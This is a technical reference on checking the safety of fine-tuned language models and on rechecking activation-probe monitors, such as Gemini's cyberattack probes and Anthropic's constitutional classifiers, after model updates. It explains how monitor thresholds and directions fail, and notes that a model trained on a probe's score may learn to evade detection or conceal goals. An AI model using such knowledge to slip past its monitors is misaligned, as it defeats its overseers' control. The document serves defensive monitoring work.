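Developers most often check a fine-tuned model's safety by giving it a set of harmful requests and having a second model grade the answers. This is also a fixed question with a scoring rule, and the grade can change for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small chat models from the Llama and Qwen families on ordinary tasks and gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts. They used Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3 to label each answer as harmful or not.

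Training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers, produced the largest increases in harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers graded harmful for the versions with the best accuracy on each task.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ARC | After school maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 48.7% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8% | 35.8% | 7.0% |
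| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 6.5% | 6.9% |

When Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the outputs, they found that models trained on single-letter answers often gave similar answers to the safety prompts, and that Llama Guard classified many of these as unsafe. The models had not become more willing to help with crimes, and a letter on its own doesn't help anyone with a harmful plan. Llama Guard was probably not built for such inputs, and its verdicts on them mean little.

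This also makes remedies harder to evaluate. SafeLoRA, which adjusts the weight changes after training to preserve safety, lowered the harmfulness of the ARC-trained Qwen3 4B from 48.7% to between 4.5% and 5.8%, depending on which version the researchers selected. It also reduced the incoherence in the Llama models. If it did the same in Qwen, part of the apparent safety gain would come from the classifier being able to judge the answers properly.

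Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of the answers (how improbable the text is under a separate language model) alongside their safety. They also suggest rewriting the safety prompts in the format of the fine-tuning task. Laubrock sets aside models that give the two answer words less than 30% of their probability. This guards against a related problem, in which the score compares two words the model would rarely produce.

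Even coherent answers gave mixed safety results. The Llama 8B model trained on maths problems ended up less harmful than the original model on one benchmark and more harmful on another. When the 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on general instructions, its rate of harmful answers fell while its rate of compliance with unsafe requests rose. The two rates can diverge because a model may respond to a dangerous request with harmless general information. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same institution, found surprising variation in safety results after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning setup. A single safety score can therefore change after fine-tuning for many reasons besides a change in the model's dispositions.

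### What a disagreement establishes

If a question scores near chance on a modified model but a newly trained probe does well, a linear classifier can read the information at that layer and position. The poor answers are therefore not evidence that training removed it. If the question's d′ is clearly negative, a misplaced threshold cannot fully explain the poor answers.

The probes' success does not show that the model "knows" the answer in any stronger sense. On the authorship texts, counting words worked at least as well as the probes, so the probes may have detected only ordinary vocabulary and style. The evidence for knowledge is stronger with negated statements, because word counts alone cannot be used to determine where a city is.

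The comparison is also uneven because the probe learns from labelled examples, while the prompt usually contains none. When Laubrock put 16 labelled texts in the prompt, the answers improved reliably in 8 of 11 conditions on the chats and 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries. Part of the gap between asking and probing therefore arose because the models had not seen which features go with which label. But the examples did not close the gap between base and post-trained models, so a lack of labelled examples cannot explain what post-training had changed.

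A disagreement between the two methods also doesn't show that a model is hiding something, because a model that misreads a question can produce the same pair of scores as one that withholds the answer. Laubrock's models trained on correct news labels were wrong about the chats because they applied a rule that works for news, not because they had a motive to deceive. A researcher would need further evidence to argue for concealment, such as the model using the information correctly in other tasks or changing its answer when it has something to gain.

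Agreement between the model's answers and a probe is weaker evidence than it seems, especially if the probe reads the last token. The activation there already contains much of the answer the model is about to give, so the probe may be detecting the model's decision instead of the fact the decision is about. The answers and the probe can also get worse together. On statements about assorted facts, post-training lowered the d′ of OLMo 3's answers from 1.61 to 1.34 and that of freshly trained probes from 1.89 to 1.64. These scores alone cannot show whether the model represented the facts less clearly after post-training or the last token just became a worse place to look for them.

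## What a short recheck of a modified model should include

A few hundred labelled texts and a few hours of computing are enough to find most of the failures described so far. There is no established standard for such a recheck, and the sequence below is this reference's own synthesis. The steps are ordered from least to most effort, so a tester can stop early if a probe clearly fails.

### What developers document

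Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use activation probes on production models. Their papers give much more detail about building probes than about maintaining them.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from halfway through the model they monitor. The researchers trained the probes on 3,175 prompts. They chose the threshold on separate validation data by minimising a weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. They then tested the probes on kinds of prompts that differed from those in the training and validation data. The paper does not give a procedure for refitting or rechecking a probe when Gemini changes.

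*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a linear probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to a separate language model for a second check. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the whole system requires about 1% more computation. The analysis in *Constitutional Classifiers++* used a probe on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, so the researchers presumably fitted a new one for Sonnet 4.5. The paper's main text doesn't say whether they tried the old probe first, or what would prompt a refit.

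The finished system ran on real traffic for a month from December 2025 in a shadow deployment, scoring exchanges without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. A developer who fine-tunes a monitored model could track the escalation rate in the same way, without labels. A jump from 5.5% to 9%, for example, would suggest that the scores had shifted, provided the traffic had not changed.

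The system also adds the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the language model's. If fine-tuning doubled the scale of the probe's scores, the effect would be the same as raising the probe's weight to 1.10. A recheck therefore has to cover the probe's threshold and every later calculation that uses its score.

Duan comes closest to proposing a maintenance policy, recommending a recheck after any fine-tuning and a spot check after quantisation, based on tests of only two models.

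### The sequence and its costs

| Step | Labels | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm tokeniser, chat template, layer and token position | None | Negligible |
| 2. Run one anchor set through both models | 100 or more per class, reusable | Seconds to minutes |
| 3. Compare AUC and score distributions | None beyond step 2 | Negligible |
| 4. Reset the threshold on benign data from the modified model | 300 to several thousand texts known to be benign | Minutes |
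| 5. Compare frozen, realigned and fresh probes | The original training labels | Minutes |
| 6. Test hard negatives, a text-only baseline and cases from the fine-tuning domain | 100 or more new labels | Minutes |
| 7. Compare with a benign fine-tune | None | One extra training run |
| 8. Make one small causal check | 20 to 50 graded answers per condition | Minutes to hours |

The computing times assume short texts and a model of about eight billion parameters. Running 7,000 texts of 100 tokens through both versions takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, at two per parameter per token. One data-centre GPU can do this in a few minutes. The Gemini researchers advise saving activations to disk when developing single-layer probes. A tester who does so can repeat steps 3 and 5 without running the models again.

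### Matching the set-up

Step 1 catches errors unrelated to training. A new chat template may add tokens at the end of the prompt, so the last token is no longer the one the builder fitted the probe on. Software packages also differ in whether "layer 12" means the activation before or after the twelfth block. The simplest test is to rerun the original model in the new pipeline and check that it reproduces a few stored scores. If the modified model needs a different template, the tester should run the anchor set through the original model with both templates to see how much of any change comes from the template.

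The anchor set should contain texts the builder did not use to fit the probe and whose labels should not change with fine-tuning. It should also resemble the inputs the monitor will receive. In the Gemini study, a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks inserted into very long prompts, with the same model and threshold. An anchor set of short prompts would not have revealed the failure on long ones.

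A recheck of a probe that scores the model's answers needs some newly labeled answers from the modified model, not only old ones. In a small comparison of 12 cases, Duan found that AUC fell by 0.082 for probes on responses and by 0.030 for probes on prompts.

In step 3, the tester computes the AUC and the mean and standard deviation of each class's scores in both models. These figures directly show an offset or a change of scale. If the gap between the class means shrinks but the spread stays the same, the cause could be rotation or lost information, and step 5 can help distinguish the two.

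### How many cases are enough

A common approximation for the standard error of an AUC of A, with n cases in each class, is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²)] / n²

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates how often two random positives both outscore one random negative, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) estimates how often one random positive outscores two random negatives. With A = 0.90 and n = 100, Q₁ is 0.818, Q₂ is 0.853 and the standard error is 0.023. (Gaussian scores would give 0.021.) The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.86 to 0.94.

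If the tester used different texts for the two models, the difference between the AUCs would have a standard error of 0.023 × √2, or 0.032. A true loss of 0.03 would be smaller than that, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 900 cases per class.

Running the same texts through both models gives a more precise estimate of the difference in AUC, because a text that is unusually hard for the probe in one model is usually hard in the other, so much of the error cancels. If each AUC estimate has standard error SE and the correlation between them is r, the standard error of their difference is SE × √(2(1 − r)). The table shows the effect for 100 cases per class.

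| Correlation r | Standard error of the difference | Chance of detecting a loss of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (different texts) | 0.032 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 0.014 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 84% |

The tester can't know r in advance, but a bootstrap accounts for it. The tester draws texts at random with replacement, keeps both models' scores for each text, and recomputes the difference in AUC. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives an interval. Texts that share a template aren't independent, so the tester should draw all the texts from a template together.

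Failing to detect a loss doesn't show that the loss is small. It is safer to decide beforehand on the largest tolerable loss in AUC, say 0.02, and to pass the probe only if the interval excludes a larger one. With 100 cases per class and r = 0.9, a probe would barely pass this test even if its measured AUC had not changed.

AUC is also a poor guide for monitors that must raise very few false alarms. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use the area under the curve of hit rate against the logarithm of the false-alarm rate, from 0.1% to 10%. They consider the hit rate at a single false-alarm rate too noisy. Each of Duan's test sets, for example, has at most about 150 negatives, so the hit rate at 1% false alarms depends on the one or two negatives with the highest scores.

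### Resetting the threshold

Frozen probes often still rank texts as well as before when their threshold fails, so a tester should reset the threshold even if AUC has not changed. Resetting it requires only benign texts. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the new threshold is the score that 1% of these texts exceed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calibrated classifiers in a similar way, to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of user conversations. Unscreened traffic also works if the share of harmful requests in it is much smaller than the target false-alarm rate.

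The number of texts limits how low a false-alarm rate the tester can verify. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 300 independent texts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 texts without a false alarm show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. In general, n texts without a false alarm give an upper bound of about 3/n. A bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 such texts, and a bound of 0.05%, the refusal rate in Anthropic's shadow deployment, requires 6,000.

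Choosing a threshold takes more data than checking one. If the tester sets the threshold at the third-highest score among 300 benign texts, the true false-alarm rate could be from 0.2% to 2.4%. With the thirtieth-highest score among 3,000 texts, the range narrows to 0.7% to 1.4%.

Once the false-alarm rate is back at its target, the tester has to measure the hit rate again on the positive anchor cases. A probe that has become worse at separating positive from negative cases will detect fewer positive cases at the new threshold.

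Duan tries realignment before recalibrating scores. The opposite order makes sense here because Duan judged repairs only by AUC.

### Frozen, realigned and fresh probes

Realignment requires no labels, but training a fresh probe does, and the number of labels can distort the comparison. If the builder trained the frozen probe on 1,000 labelled texts and the tester trains the fresh one on 200, the fresh probe may do worse simply because it had less data. The tester should therefore train a second fresh probe on the original model, using the same 200 texts. A gap between the two fresh probes is better evidence of lost information than a gap between a fresh probe and the frozen one.

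The labels can come from a separate text classifier instead of people. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their analysis probe on such a classifier's scores and found that these worked about as well as the labels from their synthetic data. Because the classifier takes only text as input, its labels for a fixed set of texts don't change when the monitored model does. However, the fresh probe will learn the classifier's mistakes.

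### A fragility measure for fine-tunes with equal accuracy

Freshly trained probes can be equally accurate on two fine-tuned models but differ in how much noise they tolerate. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measures this by adding Gaussian noise to the activations and finding the lowest noise level at which a probe's accuracy drops below 60%. A low critical noise level means that the representation is fragile.

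A probe can be equally accurate on two models but less robust to noise and later updates on one of them. Suppose the probe's weight vector has length 1. In the first model, the classes' mean scores are 2 apart, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. In the second, the means are 0.2 apart and the standard deviation is 0.1. The AUC is 0.921 in both. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every activation coordinate lowers it to 0.841 in the first model and 0.556 in the second. If a later update shifted the scores by 0.5, that would be half a standard deviation in the first model but five in the second, enough to make the old threshold useless.

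Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned an early checkpoint of OLMo-2 1B with low-rank adapters on three sets of text: fables and fairy tales, repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and general prose by Darwin. Fresh probes for moral content peaked at almost the same accuracy in all three models (0.740, 0.750 and 0.750). The average critical noise level was 7.38 for the tales, 6.94 for Darwin and 5.63 for the repeated statements.

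These figures exaggerate the difference. The noise levels came from a coarse grid, and the model trained on repeated statements had activations about 10% smaller than the others, so the same noise was larger relative to them. In a later addendum, Reblitz-Richardson computed the critical level exactly and divided each layer's activations by their typical size. The gap between the tales and the repeated statements was then 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.91.

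The result's interval barely excludes zero, and the result comes from one small model at an early stage of training. No one has yet tested whether a low critical noise level predicts which probes will fail after the next update. But the measure requires no new labels, so a tester can add it to step 5 with little extra work. Activation size also grows about eightfold from this model's early layers to its late ones, so comparisons across layers need the same correction.

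### Hard negatives, wording and the new domain

The anchor set shows whether the probe still works on familiar cases. Step 6 tests cases where failures are more likely. The hard negatives in the Gemini study include requests to explain how a past security breach happened. Some probe designs do well on ordinary traffic but much worse on these hard negatives. The probe selected for further experiments flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of the hard negatives.

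A text-only baseline is most informative when the test cases use different words from the training cases. Reblitz-Richardson built four types of sentence pairs in which the same act is good or bad depending on a mild word, such as lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother. When trained on three types and tested on the fourth, which shares almost none of their deciding words, a probe on the fully trained OLMo-2 1B reached an accuracy of 0.848, while a classifier that used only word counts reached 0.598. A tester can run the same comparison on the original and modified models. If the probe's lead over the baseline is smaller on the modified model, the probe may have become more dependent on wording.

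A recheck should include both positive and negative cases from the fine-tuning domain, because training changed the model most directly there. If a developer trained a model on legal work, for example, the set needs harmful requests in legal language and harmless ones that sound suspicious.

### A benign fine-tune and a causal check

If the scores have changed, a benign fine-tune helps to show why. The tester trains the original model on harmless, unrelated text with the same method and number of training steps, then repeats steps 2 and 3. Harmless training can shift activations a lot and trigger alarms, so a shift that also appears in this comparison model probably comes from the training method, while one that appears only in the real fine-tune is more likely to come from its data. A single comparison run doesn't show how much such runs vary, so a second run with another random seed is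 worthwhile if the decision depends on a small difference.

The causal check tests whether the probe's direction still affects behaviour. The tester shifts activations along the direction on 20 to 50 prompts and records whether the relevant behaviour, such as refusal, changes. As a control, the tester also applies shifts of equal length along several random directions. The shift should come some way before the last token, because a shift at the last token is almost certain to affect the answer. It must also be small enough to leave the text coherent.

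The check matters most for claims that the probe tracks a belief or intention of the model, since a reliable correlation is enough for monitoring.

### Interpreting the pattern of results

| Pattern | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| AUC unchanged, both classes shifted by about the same amount | Offset | Reset the threshold and measure the hit rate again |
| AUC unchanged, gap and spread multiplied by the same factor | Change of scale | Reset the threshold and any weights or probabilities based on the score |
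| Frozen probe worse, realigned and fresh probes recover | Rotation | Use the realigned or fresh probe with a new threshold |
| Frozen and realigned probes worse, fresh probe recovers | A poor map, a nonlinear change, or a new feature that fits the old labels | Add alignment texts and test the fresh probe as a new instrument |
| All three worse than a fresh probe on the original model | Lost information at that layer and position | Try other layers and tokens, then consider a text classifier |
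| Anchor results good, errors concentrated where the construct and its correlates disagree | Changed construct | Collect labels for those cases and reconsider what the probe should measure |

Several causes can occur together. The cause in the last row is the hardest to rule out, because a newly trained probe can have a high AUC even if the construct it measures has changed.

Suppose the model refuses 95% of harmful requests and does not refuse 95% of harmless ones. A fresh probe that perfectly detects refusal, and nothing else, then has an AUC of 0.95 for harm, which most testers would accept. In a set of 200 texts, refusal and harm would disagree in only ten, and only those ten would expose the error. The tester has to seek out such cases deliberately, and 40 of them are more useful for finding the error than another thousand ordinary ones.

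### A full recheck with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A company uses a probe to detect harmful requests to its chat model and passes every flagged request to a text classifier. At the threshold the company uses, the probe has a 5% false alarm rate on the original model. The company then fine-tunes the model with a low-rank adapter to answer pharmacists' questions.

The tokeniser, template, layer and position are the same for both models, and the pipeline reproduces the stored scores. The tester runs 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests through each model. In the modified model, the mean score rises from 0 to 0.6 for harmless requests and from 2.5 to 2.7 for harmful ones. The standard deviation is 1 for both groups in both models. AUC falls from 0.961 to 0.931. A paired bootstrap gives a range of 0.01 to 0.05 for this drop, so the change is probably real.

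At the old threshold of 1.64, false alarms have risen from 5% to 15%, and the probe catches 85% of harmful requests instead of 80%. The tester scores 3,000 benign requests and raises the threshold to 2.24, which brings false alarms back to 5%. The probe then catches 68% of harmful requests, down from 80% at the same false-alarm rate before the modification, even though AUC fell by only 0.03.

| | Original model | Modified model, frozen probe | Modified model, realigned probe |
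|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on the anchor set | 0.961 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| Harmful requests caught at 5% false alarms | 80% | 68% | 78% |

A fresh probe trained on the original labels reaches 0.960. So far, the pattern is a rotation with an offset, and the realigned probe recovers nearly all of the lost performance once it has its own threshold.

In the new domain, however, the probe misses more harmful requests. The tester writes 40 harmful requests in the language of a pharmacist. The probe flagged 30 of them on the original model, but the realigned probe flags 14 on the modified one. It misses 17 that were flagged before and catches one that was missed, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The fresh probe flags only 15, because its training data includes no labeled pharmacy requests. False alarms on 60 harmless pharmacy questions have hardly changed.

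The tester then trains the original model on general customer-service dialogues for the same number of steps. This shifts the harmless scores by 0.5 and lowers AUC to 0.936, but the realigned probe still flags 29 of the 40 pharmacy requests. The training method therefore seems to cause the offset and rotation, while the pharmacy data seems to cause the missed requests.

For the causal check, the tester takes 20 harmful requests that the probe missed. The modified model refuses three of them. When the tester shifts the activations along the realigned probe's direction, the model refuses 13, compared with about four under random shifts of the same length. The direction still influences refusal, but the modified model's activations no longer move along it when a harmful request is written in professional language.

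The company can use the realigned probe for general traffic, but it should send all pharmacy requests to the text classifier until it has enough labels to fit a probe that covers them. It also has to decide which of the 40 requests it considers harmful when a pharmacist asks. If some are acceptable in the new product, their labels are wrong and the lower scores may be right.

### When a short recheck is not enough

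If developers used the probe's score, or something close to it, as a training signal, the model may have learned to avoid detection on the kinds of text in the anchor set. The tester then needs a new probe and new test cases that were not used in training.

Passing a fixed set of cases is also weak evidence that a probe will withstand determined attackers. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break Anthropic's production system and found one serious vulnerability. A developer who relies on a probe to stop skilled misuse needs to repeat this kind of testing after a substantial update.

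Some properties have no trusted labels. A tester can usually tell whether a request is harmful, but not whether a model is concealing a goal, so an ordinary fine-tune has no anchor set for concealed goals. Tests on model organisms, which are deliberately trained to have a trait, can then show that a probe detects certain installed traits, but this is much weaker evidence than checking the probe against trusted labels on the fine-tuned model.

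The tester should compare every new version with the model on which the builder calibrated the probe, because small losses can accumulate over many updates. If ten updates each lower AUC by 0.01 and the tester compares each version only with the previous one, every update may pass even though the total loss reaches 0.10. Picking the best layer or threshold on the same anchor set each time also gradually fits the probe to that set, so the tester should leave part of it unused until the final check.

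After a change of architecture or a new pre-training run, there is little reason to expect the old probe's weights to work, so it is simpler to build a new probe and validate it from the beginning.
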